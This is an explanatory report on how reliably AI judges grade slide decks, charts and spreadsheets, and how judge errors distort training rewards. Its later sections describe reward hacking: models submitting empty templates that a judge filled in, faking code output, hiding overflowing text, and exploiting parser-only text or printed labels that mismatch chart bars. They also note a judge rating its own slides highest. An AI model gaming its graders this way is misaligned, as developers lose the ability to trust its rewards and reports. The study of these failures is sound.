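*PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents edit 100 real slide decks according to written instructions, such as moving text into the speaker notes or matching pictures to captions. Each task comes with a correct version of the finished deck and a detailed description of what it should contain. Two GPT-5.2 judges then score the agent's version from 0 to 5. The judge for visual quality sees screenshots of the edited deck and the correct one, while the judge for instruction following sees a structured list of differences between the files and no images.

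In a blind study, 25 experts rated a 10% sample on the same scale. The last row of the table shows how consistent each judge was when it graded the same work five times.

| Measure | Instruction following (file data) | Visual quality (screenshots) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with experts | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Work on which most of the five runs agreed | 78% | 95% |

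Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.71 means the visual judge ordered about 86% of pairs the same way as the experts. For instruction following, the figure is 76%.

Only the visual-quality result tests a judge that looks at slides, and that judge was given the correct deck for comparison. A judge grading a new deck made from a brief has no correct deck to compare it with. The sample is also small, about ten of the 100 decks. The experts rated the work of three agents, whose average scores for instruction following ranged from 1.75 to 3.86. If the correlations cover all three, some of the agreement comes from telling a poor agent from a good one, which is easier than ranking two good decks.

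Some small errors might never reach the visual judge. Before it runs, software compares each edited slide with the correct one and automatically accepts the edited slide if the two images are similar enough. On the revenue slide, changing 12% to 21% in the title alters very few pixels, so the slide might pass at this step. The other judge could still catch the change in the file data.

### Adding a checklist

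*InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, to grade interactive science demonstrations that AI models had programmed, such as a simulation of a weight on a spring. The judge received a screenshot of the demonstration, a screenshot of a correct version and a checklist, and gave a score from 1 to 5.

Chen and colleagues inspected 200 of the judge's decisions by hand and found fewer than 5% wrong. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. They don't say whether the inspectors reached their own decisions before seeing the judge's, as the raters in *ReDeck* did. People who see a decision first may accept one they wouldn't have reached themselves.

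The judge made several mistakes that matter for business charts. It misread axis values and labels, took differences in colour or line thickness for scientific errors, and marked down valid layouts that differed from the example. In crowded screenshots, it overlooked parts that were correct.

Chen and colleagues also had human experts score 30 outputs, then changed what the judge received:

| What the judge received | Rank correlation with experts |
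|---|---|
| Screenshot, correct example and checklist | 0.88 |
| Screenshot and checklist | 0.82 |
| Screenshot only | 0.74 |
| Screenshot and correct example | 0.38 |
| Program code only | 0.14 |

The checklist helped much more than the example did. The judge did far worse with the example but no checklist than with the screenshot alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that it then judged outputs by their overall resemblance to the example and favoured ones that looked plausible but were scientifically wrong. A developer who adds an analyst's own slide as a reference should therefore also list what to compare.

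The exact correlations may be unreliable, because their published significance values can't all come from one sample of 30. A correlation of 0.14 would need more than a thousand scores to be as significant as the paper reports.

Agreement also varied by subject, from 0.96 in chemistry to 0.70 in earth science and 0.69 in computer science. Chen and colleagues attribute the two low figures mainly to dense, multi-panel screens and partly correct layouts. If the 30 outputs were spread evenly over the five subjects, each figure is based on only six, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, the pattern fits the trouble models have with crowded charts.

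### Rating charts without an example

Agreement is much weaker when the judge has only the chart. *VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,090 charts, multi-chart images and dashboards collected from the web. Three crowd workers scored each image from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including data fidelity, readability and colour. Three experts then reviewed the scores and resolved disagreements.

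The researchers tested 12 models on 648 of the images and trained several small open models on human scores for other images. The table shows four of the models as released and the best of those they trained, the 7-billion-parameter VisJudge. Human scores averaged 3.13 across the whole collection.

| Model | Average error (points) | Correlation, overall | Correlation, data fidelity | Average score given |
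|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.553 | 0.428 | 0.255 | 3.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.482 | 0.381 | 3.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.622 | 0.465 | 0.393 | 3.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.662 | 0.265 | 0.178 | 3.02 |
| VisJudge | 0.421 | 0.687 | 0.574 | 3.11 |

Most of the human scores lie close together, so an average error of about half a point is larger than it sounds. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.72 and roughly follow a bell curve. Someone who gave every chart a 3.13 without looking at it would therefore be wrong by about 0.57 points on average. GPT-5's average error is only slightly lower than that, and the other three untrained models in the table do worse. The models' scores still carry some information, because they correlate with people's, but they are too generous or too spread out to use as they stand.

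Dashboards were the hardest type. GPT-5's scores for data fidelity were unrelated to people's scores, with a correlation of −0.013. This may be partly because few dashboards were bad. People scored only 1.3% of them below 2 overall, compared with 12.5% of single charts. When most work is similar in quality, a judge's errors are large relative to the real differences, and the correlation falls. The same judge could look reliable on a mixture of good and bad decks but unreliable on decks from several leading models.

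Training on human scores made a large difference, and it also helped with another task. Xie and colleagues used VisJudge to give feedback to a system that writes and revises charts. Across seven chart-generating models, the charts' scores rose by an average of 6 points. When the feedback came from VisJudge's base model, which lacked this training, the scores fell by more than 2 points.

All the untrained models in the table now have successors, which may agree with people more closely. The study is therefore better evidence of what to measure than of how well a judge from late 2026 would perform.

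### Scores that depend on the judge

A correlation measures whether two graders' scores move together, not whether they are equally strict. If a judge scored every deck exactly one point lower than people did, its correlation with them would be 1, but it would fail many decks that people would pass.

Experts scored PPTPilot, the editing agent that Ofengenden and colleagues built, higher than the GPT-5.2 judges did. The experts' averages were 3.86 for instruction following and 3.81 for visual quality, while the judges' averages on the full set of 100 decks were 2.57 and 2.69. The experts rated only a sample, so easier decks could explain some of the difference. The visual judge's prompt may also have lowered its scores, because it called for harsh scoring and instructed the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt.

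The information a judge receives can change its scores just as much. When Ofengenden and colleagues gave the judge only slide images, without the file data, its scores averaged 3.76 for instruction following and 4.54 for visual quality, compared with 2.36 and 2.40 for the two-judge design. They conclude that the judge without file data is too lenient because it misses errors. That is plausible, but they don't report how closely each design matched the experts, whose averages for PPTPilot were nearer to the image-only scores.

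Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2, ChatGPT's score for instruction following rose from 1.21 to 1.97, while that of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, fell from 2.07 to 1.92, which put ChatGPT slightly ahead. PPTPilot came first under both judges, and Ofengenden and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, but second and third place swapped.

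In *InteractScience*, three judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.96, although their average scores for the same screenshots ranged from 45.9 to 51.3 out of 100. This agreement gives some support to the ranking, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistake, as every model did on Surge AI's Sankey diagram.

PresentBench, a 2026 benchmark with 238 slide-making tasks, grades decks with a checklist. *ReDeck* lists it among the benchmarks whose judges have been compared with human graders, but omits it from the main results because PresentBench scores are known to shift when the judge model changes. Comparing one judge model with human graders therefore doesn't establish how well a different model would agree with them.

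### How far people agree with each other

Human graders also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. The experimental automated grader for OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a benchmark of professional work products, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The 5-point gap is larger than it looks because some agreement happens by chance. If guessing would match an expert half the time, the grader beats guessing by 16 points and a second expert beats it by 21, so the grader achieves about three quarters of the second expert's improvement over guessing. Even when the rates of disagreement are similar, the reasons may differ. Two experts may disagree over which of two sound reports is more persuasive, while the grader may disagree with both because it misread a table.

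*ReDeck* gives a similar comparison for slides, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance:

| What they graded | People with each other | Judge with the majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| Layout faults | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Answers to questions about the deck's content | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| How well the deck organises information | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Appearance | 0.64 | 0.57 |

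Agreement is slightly lower for the judge than for people in every row, and it is lowest for both on appearance. Each row comes from only ten items, so the differences between rows may be due to chance.

### Wrong numbers behind a high correlation

A model judge can rank decks much as people do and still miss a wrong number, especially if the people missed it too. Suppose six analysts each make a version of the revenue slide. A judge and a group of people rate the slides from 0 to 100 on overall quality, and the people don't recalculate the growth rate. Slide A looks the best, but the 21% revenue growth in its title is wrong.

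| Slide | Growth in the title | People's rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% (wrong) | 90 | 88 |
| B | 12% | 80 | 84 |
| C | 12% | 70 | 72 |
| D | 12% | 60 | 55 |
| E | 12% | 40 | 45 |
| F | 12% | 20 | 25 |

The correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings is 0.99, and a study that reported only that number would call the judge excellent. If an accountant then checked the figures and lowered the human rating of slide A from 90 to 20, the correlation would drop to 0.41, even though the judge's ratings were unchanged. The original correlation was high because the judge had the same taste in slides as the human graders and had also missed the problem with slide A's figures.

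The human scores in Xie and colleagues' study have this limitation even for data fidelity. The charts came from the web, usually without their source data, so the raters could assess only visible problems, such as a truncated axis or bars out of proportion to their labels. Even a careful rater would have given full marks to a neat chart drawn from outdated figures.

A study that measures model judges by their agreement with human graders can mark a judge down for a correct criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one dashboard 2.94 because of an inconsistency in its data, while people gave it 4.17. Xie and colleagues present this as excessive strictness, since the dashboard was good overall. They say the same about a chart that Gemini rated 2.33, compared with 3.56 from people, because it had two vertical axes. The human scores may well be a better measure of general quality, but someone who needs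 the figures in a financial report to be right might prefer the grader that objected to the inconsistency.

Having people check every number would help, but a correlation could still hide the problem because wrong numbers are usually rare. Suppose that a share *p* of decks contains a wrong figure, and that careful raters lower the score of each by *d* standard deviations. The judge misses every wrong figure but otherwise gives exactly the same scores as the raters. If wrong figures are as common in good decks as in bad ones, the correlation is

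1 / √(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²)

If 5% of decks contained wrong numbers and careful raters deducted two standard deviations for them, a judge that never caught a wrong number would still have an agreement of 0.92 with those raters. That is higher than the agreement between judges and experts in *PPTArena* and *InteractScience*.

To learn whether a judge catches wrong numbers, researchers have to count those cases separately, as *ReDeck* did for layout faults. That takes more examples than most of these studies had. Even if a judge caught every wrong number, researchers would need about 60 of them to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. If one deck in 20 contains a wrong number, people would have to check about 1,200 decks to find 60. Planting errors takes much less work, though planted errors may not resemble accidental ones.

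## How misreadings become wrong grades and wrong training rewards

A deck's grade combines many readings, and a training run combines many thousands of grades. The damage from a given error rate therefore depends on how the grade combines the readings and on whether the judge repeats the same mistakes.

### Twenty checks on one deck

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, a deck meets all of them, and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the deck passes all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 82%. To pass 95% of such decks, the judge would need about 99.7% accuracy on each criterion.

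Most mistakes under such a strict rule are false fails. A deck with one fault passes only if the judge misses that fault and gets the other 19 criteria right, which would happen about 2% of the time at 95% accuracy. Giving a mark for each criterion met is less harsh, but it does a poor job of separating good decks from slightly flawed ones. At the same accuracy, the flawless deck would earn 19 marks on average and the deck with one fault would earn 18.1. Random errors typically move either total by about one mark, so the worse deck will often tie or win.

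Real errors are rarely independent. The next table, also illustrative, shows judges that are each right on 95% of checks overall and differ only in how their errors are distributed.

| Where the errors fall | Flawless decks that pass all 20 checks |
|---|---|
| At random across all decks | 36% |
| Only on one deck in five, where the judge gets 75% of checks right | 80% |
| Only on one deck in ten, where it gets 50% right | 90% |
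| Only on one deck in 20, where it gets every check wrong | 95% |

The WildTableBench results suggest that errors on tables cluster, so the 36% is probably too pessimistic for many judges. But clustered errors repeatedly affect the same kind of deck, so if a judge can't follow dense tables, the analysts who include them will keep losing marks.

### Flags on mostly correct work

As with layout faults, many of a judge's flags will be false alarms when wrong figures are rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 decks contain 2,000 figures and 5% of them are wrong. The judge catches 70% of the wrong figures and flags 3% of the correct ones.

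| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct figures | 57 | 1,843 | 1,900 |
| Total | 127 | 1,873 | 2,000 |

Only 70 of the 127 flags, or about 55%, point to a real error.

When the work has fewer errors, a smaller share of the judge's flags are right. If only 1% of the figures were wrong, about 19% of the same judge's flags would be right. As a model improves during training, the judge's flags therefore become less reliable.

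If each deck has 20 of these figures and the errors are independent, about 36% of the decks have no wrong figures. The judge passes 54% of those decks and 12% of the others. Overall, 27% of the decks pass, and more than a quarter of the passing decks contain at least one wrong figure.

### The expected reward

In the simplest kind of training reward, a deck earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Let *p* be the probability that the model's deck is truly good enough, *a* the judge's false-pass rate and *b* its false-fail rate. The deck can earn the reward in two ways:

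- It is good, with probability *p*, and the judge accepts it, with probability 1 − *b*.
- It is bad, with probability 1 − *p*, and the judge accepts it anyway, with probability *a*.

Adding the two gives the expected reward:

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

The first term, *a*, is the average reward a model would get if all its decks were bad. The factor in front of *p* measures how much the reward rises as the work improves, and it is 1 for a perfect judge. In the illustration above, *a* is about 0.12 and *b* about 0.46, so the factor is 0.42. If a model's share of flawless decks rises by 10 percentage points, its average reward rises by only about 4.

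The same formula applies to a benchmark. Suppose 40% of model A's decks and 60% of model B's are flawless. With these error rates, the judge would pass 29% of A's decks and 37% of B's, shrinking B's lead from 20 points to 8. The order is still right because the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If model B used denser tables and the judge wrongly failed 70% of its flawless decks, the judge would pass only 23% of B's decks and rank B below A, even though more of B's decks are flawless.

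### Random errors slow training

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They assume that a judge makes mistakes at random, at rates that don't vary with the content of the work.

Many current training methods have the model attempt the same task several times, then reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. The constant *a* raises every attempt's expected score equally, so it drops out, but the factor 1 − *a* − *b* remains. When that factor is small, a good deck often scores no better than a bad one, and the model needs many more comparisons to learn which is better. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the factor, so at 0.42 a training run would need nearly six times as many grades as with a perfect judge.

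In *Rate or Fate*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model a whole training run mathematically and find that the sign of the factor determines the direction of training. Bad work gradually disappears when the factor is positive and takes over when it is negative. When it is zero, as with a judge that passes everything or grades at random, the model being trained drifts. They also trained a small model to write Python code, with random errors added to the reward, and the direction of training again switched at zero.

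Noise of this kind changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, provided the model sometimes produces good work at the start. False fails especially slow the final stage. According to Rad and colleagues, late in training, ten times as many steps cut the remaining errors to about a hundredth if the judge never fails good work, but only to about a tenth if it sometimes does.

### Repeated errors change what the model learns

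A judge that can't read the revenue slide's footnote makes systematic errors about it. If the judge always fails the slide on the criterion for disclosing discontinued operations, the slide scores the same with or without the footnote, and training gives the model no reason to include one. The same is true if the judge always passes the slide. If the footnote also makes the slide look slightly more crowded, and another criterion penalises crowding, the model gets a higher reward for leaving it out.

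Training can also make the faults a judge misses more common. Suppose 60 of a model's first 100 slides are sound, 35 have a fault the judge catches, and 5 have a wrong bar height it misses. The judge passes 65 slides. If training removes the faults it catches and leaves the other two kinds of slide in the same proportion, about 92% of the slides will be sound and 8% will have a wrong bar height. The judge will then pass every slide, and the share of faulty slides it passes will have risen from 12.5% (5 of 40) to 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

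Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models answered about 20% of problems correctly at the start and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. They then introduced various faults into the checker and compared the results.

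| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are close but wrong | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

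When the checker accepted near misses, its false-pass rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every attempt then earned the reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to mention "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output.

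The near-miss result applies to charts because a judge that can't tell a bar at 56 from one at 58 acts like a checker that accepts near misses. Training on its verdicts doesn't reward a model for being more precise than that. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, final accuracy was lower than when they accepted both, even though the checker made fewer mistakes at the start. A judge that tends to read bars too high could therefore do more harm than one whose errors fall evenly on both sides, and an error rate measured before training wouldn't reveal this.

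Repeated false fails did less damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. With slides, such a workaround may be harmless or even useful, as when a model that loses marks for small footnotes learns to write larger ones. But the model may also learn to avoid dense tables, and if the judge rejects everything in some category of work, training can't improve the model's work in that category.

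These experiments used one arithmetic task, text answers and faults the researchers chose. A visual judge will have many faults at once, some too rare or irregular for a model to exploit. The results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Training on visual scores

The clearest success with a visual judge is *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write web pages and used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to score screenshots of the results. The judge also saw the user's request and the code, and a page that failed to render received no reward. Five people then ran pages from 100 tasks without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they preferred the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on 50 tasks and the original on 20, with no difference on the other 30.

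Automated tests of whether the pages worked showed smaller gains. The trained model passed 67.5% of one set, compared with 65.0% before training. A simpler version, trained on the visual scores but not to revise its own pages, passed only 63.25%, even though its visual scores had risen. The difference is small, but it shows that pages can look better while working less well. Part of the main improvement may also have come from the rule about rendering, since the share of pages that rendered properly, which software can check without a VLM, rose from about 40% to 80% during training.

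Slides have been harder. Pan and colleagues trained the same slide-writing model, GLM-4.7-Flash, with different rewards, and people with design experience then rated the layouts without knowing their source. In the last two columns, lower is better.

| Training reward | People's rating | Correct proportions | Overlaps and overflow | Empty space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 36% | 0.126 | 0.059 |
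| GPT-5-nano, from the rendered slide | not rated | 37% | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5-mini, from the slide's code | 3.31 | 64% | 0.161 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5-mini, from the rendered slide | 3.35 | 45% | 0.106 | 0.049 |
| Software rules | 3.56 | 85% | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Training on GPT-5-mini's visual scores barely changed how people rated the slides, and training on GPT-5-nano's scores made overlaps and empty space worse. Training on software rules did best on the measures those rules rewarded, so the human ratings are a fairer comparison. People also rated the slides from rule-based training higher. Both judges were small models because Pan and colleagues considered GPT-5.2 too expensive for training. A stronger judge might have helped more.

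The visual judge's main weakness was that it often gave no useful signal. The model wrote eight slides for each prompt, and in about 30% of these groups GPT-5-mini gave all eight the same reward, so the researchers had to discard them. The rules gave all eight slides the same reward in 0.14% of groups.

Many developers combine visual scores with other checks, which makes the judge's own contribution hard to isolate. The reward in *Learning to Present* (2026) combined structural checks, aesthetic scores from a language model and a test of whether the slides conveyed their purpose. The trained model improved by 33.1% over its untrained version, but that figure doesn't show which part of the reward was responsible. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) cited "the instability of learned critics" and replaced the visual judge in its layout reward with five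 software rules, which cover proportions, empty space, overlaps, balance and font readability. A slide could satisfy all five even if its title gave growth as 21% when the true figure was 12%.

### High rewards for bad work

Reward hacking is when a model earns high rewards without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a case in a system that makes slides and interactive pages for schools. An early version, trained on a mixture of VLM scores and rules, made educational games that looked convincing but were unplayable. Its games scored 18.8 out of 100 on a test that operated the controls. The developers then built such a test into the reward, and the released model scored 57.6.

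Human testers found that the share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10%, but this is less convincing than the gap in the test scores. The testers seem to have tried only 24 pages before the fix and 30 after it, which would mean six unusable pages and then three, a difference that chance could explain.

The same report gives a milder example of a judge shaping the work. The developers rendered candidate training slides, had a multimodal model score them, and used the scores to filter them. The remaining slides were "safe and sparse", with 14.4 elements on average.

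Rewards can rise during training even when performance doesn't improve. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judged whether a simulated robot had succeeded at assembling a nut. The VLM's judgments showed increasing success during training, but the robot never completed the task. The cause was a high rate of false passes, which the researchers could detect only because the simulator recorded the true outcome.

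*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) used a VLM's judgments to steer an image generator towards "an analog clock showing exactly 4:45". The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face and the hands in the wrong place, and the VLM scored it highly. This was a search for a single image rather than training, but a generator could use the same shortcut on a slide. VLMs read printed values much better than they read bar heights, so a generator could get full marks by printing "56" above a bar drawn at 50.

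Models can also learn to exploit scoring rules written in software. Pan and colleagues' model learned to hide text that ran off the slide and to add textured backgrounds so that empty areas no longer counted as empty. The researchers found these tricks by inspecting the output and changed the rules to block them. Finding out why a VLM gave a slide 4.7 instead of 4.5 is harder, and correcting the error is harder still.

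### Judges that share the model's blind spots

A model that misreads a table when it writes a report may misread it in the same way when it grades one. Suppose 5% of the figures in a first draft are wrong and the model catches 70% of these errors when it checks its own work, leaving 1.5% of the figures wrong. An independent judge that also catches 70% of errors would reduce this to 0.45%. A copy of the same model might catch almost none of those remaining errors, because the model has already missed them once. Both judges would score 70% on a test with randomly planted errors, so such a test could badly overstate how well a model grades work from its own model family.

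In Pan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 rated slides from ten systems and gave its own the highest score, 4.15. People rated eight of the ten systems and put GPT-5.2's slides last, at 3.08. GPT-5.2 may miss the same flaws when it grades slides as when it makes them, or it may prefer its own style. GPT-5-mini, from the same company, ranked GPT-5.2's slides seventh, so the bias may not extend to the whole model family.

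The researchers also suspect that GPT-5-mini favoured the model trained on its own scores, because it rated that model's slides 0.025 points above those of a rule-trained model that people preferred. The evidence is weak, since the gap is small and GPT-5-mini rated the best rule-trained model higher than both.

A model can still improve when its training judge comes from the same model family. *ReLook* used a Qwen judge to train a Qwen model and a Llama model. On one benchmark, the Qwen model gained 6.3 points and the Llama model gained 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored both, so the larger gain wasn't just the Qwen judge favoring a Qwen model. A judge from another company isn't necessarily independent either, since models from different companies all failed on Surge AI's Sankey diagram.

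### When nobody checks the verdict

An error rate measured on a fixed set of work understates the risk of using a terminal grader in training, because the model's work shifts towards whatever the grader accepts. Khan and colleagues warn that rewards from such judges could reinforce the errors they fail to penalise. Developers can't detect this from the reward alone, since a run that exploits a blind spot and a run that succeeds can both end near the maximum.

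*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a model to propose scientific ideas, using a language model as a judge to compare each proposal with a real paper's abstract. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds of training, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The model had learned to submit an empty template with a note such as "your answer here", and the judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and rewarded it. The researchers discovered this only when they read some of the top-scoring answers, and they changed the judge.

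Using an accurate checker for only some training steps can be enough to offset a faulty one. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one at regular intervals. Where the fault had made learning stall, using the accurate checker every tenth step mostly restored learning. The models kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker but learned to combine it with correct answers. Where the fault had made accuracy collapse, using the accurate checker every tenth step only delayed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented it.

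## Grading designs that rely less on reading the image

A judge that misreads small type may only need a sharper image or a tool that enlarges part of it. Often, software can extract the same words and numbers from the native file, so the judge doesn't need the image. Developers have tried both approaches. They have also tried stating the correct values in the rubric and setting rules for passing doubtful cases to a person.

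### Larger images and tools

The simplest change is to send each slide as a separate image at 1920 by 1080 pixels. The revenue slide's footnote is then large enough for recent models to read, and each slide costs about one cent on Claude Opus 5.5. But a judge that receives one slide per request can't detect that growth is 12% on slide 3 and 14% on slide 9. Adding the text of the whole deck to every request would largely fix that.

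Higher image resolution does little for a judge that reads the wrong row or misjudges a bar against its axis, but tools can help with those errors. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes judges that crop and zoom, run code or take screenshots. A judge that runs code can measure a chart instead of estimating by eye. Suppose the revenue chart's axis has 0 at pixel row 900 and 60 at row 360. Each million dollars is then 9 pixels high, so a bar with its top at row 396 represents (900 − 396) / 9 = $56 million. The judge still has to find the right bar and the right axis labels.

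In Anthropic's own tests, cropping and code nearly tripled Claude Opus 5's score on Chartography, although that benchmark's questions specify what to look for.

More inspection doesn't always produce a better answer. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks about scientific images, and models can run code and enlarge the images. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are correct. On 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol had 59%. Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol.

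One task used a gel image, in which a protein's vertical position indicates its molecular weight. Models had to estimate the weight range of spot 22, in kilodaltons (kDa).

| Model | Turns | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Enlarged the image once | 40–50 kDa (correct) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Cropped, measured and calculated | 40–50 kDa (correct) |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Viewed 20 images, with grids and reference lines | 50–70 kDa (wrong) |

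Grok seems to have used the position of the printed label "22" instead of the faint spot beside it. This is a locating error, so measuring more carefully doesn't correct it.

Astra enlarged the 412 by 409 pixel image once. This added no detail, but it spread the existing detail over 2,704 patches of 32 by 32 pixels instead of 169, which may have made the spot easier to place.

Tool use can also be expensive. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per task and Grok 4.7 cost $1.77. At those prices, 100,000 grades in a training run would cost $6,000 or $177,000. Choosing a cheaper model may not help if it uses tools poorly. *AgroTools* (2026) tested 13 models on farming tasks and found that tools helped strong models more, while weaker ones often struggled with long tool instructions and made invalid calls.

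A judge that zooms must also decide where to look. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) proves a limit on how much of an image the judge can skip. Suppose two images differ only in one object that is too small to detect in the overview. Until the judge enlarges the part that contains the object, it has the same information about both images, so it can't give the right report for both. To keep its error rate on each image at or below *δ*, it must enlarge, on average, at least 1 − 2*δ* of the area where the object could be, which is 90% for a 5% error rate.

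Zooming therefore saves a lot when a criterion concerns one footnote, but very little when the judge must confirm that a dense table has no errors. The proof assumes the overview contains no trace of the object, but a slide's overview usually shows where the text is, so a judge can safely skip most blank areas.

### Exact values from the native file

Grading the file instead of a picture of it prevents misread digits if the file contains the values. A spreadsheet cell can store both a formula and its last calculated result, but some software that writes workbooks saves only the formula.

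In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, used spreadsheet tools to inspect 242 workbooks by GPT-6 Astra. It graded each workbook three times as submitted and three times after Excel had recalculated it. The researchers counted a workbook as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that should have changed matched a correct version.

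| | As submitted | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong workbooks that passed, range over three gradings | 43–52% | 30–35% |
| Workbooks whose verdict changed between gradings | 16.5% | 9.1% |

One bond-model workbook treated an entire final payment of $15,900 as interest and showed a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. The judge gave the submitted file full marks because it rated the formulas correct. After the workbook was recalculated, the judge gave it 2.7 out of 4 and identified both errors.

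About a third of the wrong workbooks passed even though the judge could read every cell exactly, so misread images are only one source of false passes. A judge can overlook a wrong cell in a file as it can on a page, and the median task in this benchmark has 142 cells to check and 6,374 that must stay unchanged.

The judge's accuracy also depended on the rubric. Across workbooks from three models, it passed 29.5% of the wrong ones with Hasanbeig and colleagues' rubrics, which came from a system that had seen what changed between the original and the correct workbook. With a rubric that a model had written from the task and the original workbook, it passed 42.6%. Requiring full marks to pass reduced false passes to 9.0% but also failed more than a third of the nearly complete workbooks. Some of these errors may not be the judge's, since AI reviewers found mistakes in the "correct" workbook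 for 11 of 19 disputed tasks.

Software that compares cells can be too strict. The benchmark's checker failed all 37 workbooks whose only differences were in cells the task hadn't asked to change. One of them had a link to a cell that calculates 0.053 in place of a typed 0.053, and the task had asked for this kind of repair. Others may have contained real damage.

The study provides no evidence on charts. Hasanbeig and colleagues left out 24 visualization tasks because the checker compares only cells.

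*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to many kinds of office work. Software extracts the contents of the deliverable, and a model judges each of about 42 criteria separately, with the request and source files attached. When the work misses a criterion, the system decides whether the work, the task or the criterion is at fault, and it rewrites faulty tasks and criteria. The average number of faulty items fell to zero within three rounds, partly because the system discards any task that still has one. One model, GLM-5.2, wrote the tasks, did the work and graded it, so the same blind spot could affect every step. The researchers then trained another model on records of that work. Its benchmark scores improved, but they don't measure how accurate the grading was.

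### What parsing leaves out

Parsing a file, or extracting its contents, can lose information that a reader would see. A plain list of cell values, for example, omits fill colours and pasted diagrams. In *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, the answers to 21 of the 70 tasks depend on layout or formatting. A fill colour may mark a record as invalid, and one workbook labels an electrical cabinet only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet.

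Parsing can also recover text that a reader can't see. If the chart's legend covers the footnote on the revenue slide, the parser still returns the whole footnote, so a judge working from the text would pass the disclosure criterion. The judge would also pass it if the footnote were white on a white background. A model trained on this judge's grades could learn to put required sentences where only the parser finds them.

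Software can detect some layout faults by comparing the positions of boxes in the file. But some overlaps are deliberate, such as text on a coloured shape, and whether a sentence fits its box depends on the font and line breaks. A grader has to render the slide to judge these cases.

### A twelve-slide montage

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code and Pixels*, combine the two kinds of evidence to grade decks from several slide-making systems. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, receives the brief, the text of the PowerPoint file, a record of any failed slides, and one image showing all the slides in order. It rates design, content and compliance with the brief, and flags any slide with severe overlap, clipping or content beyond the edge. Software then calculates the share of slides without those faults.

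This lets the judge take the wording from the file and use the image for appearance. It also shows the judge the whole deck at once, so it can notice an inconsistent style or a missing section, but each slide appears at a lower resolution. The table shows the effect on a 12-slide deck in a montage of four columns and three rows with no gaps. The developer renders each slide at 1920 by 1080 pixels, for a montage of 7680 by 3240, unless the first column gives another size.

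| Image and model | Pixels per slide | Height of 9-point type | Height of a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slide per image, Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 × 1080 | 18 px | 13 px |
| Montage of 1920 × 1080, Claude 4.7 and later | 480 × 270 | 4.5 px | 3 px |
| Montage, Claude before 4.7 | 392 × 220 | 3.7 px | 2.6 px |
| Montage, Claude 4.7 and later | 644 × 362 | 6 px | 4 px |
| Montage, GPT-6 Astra, high | about 610 × 340 | 6 px | 4 px |
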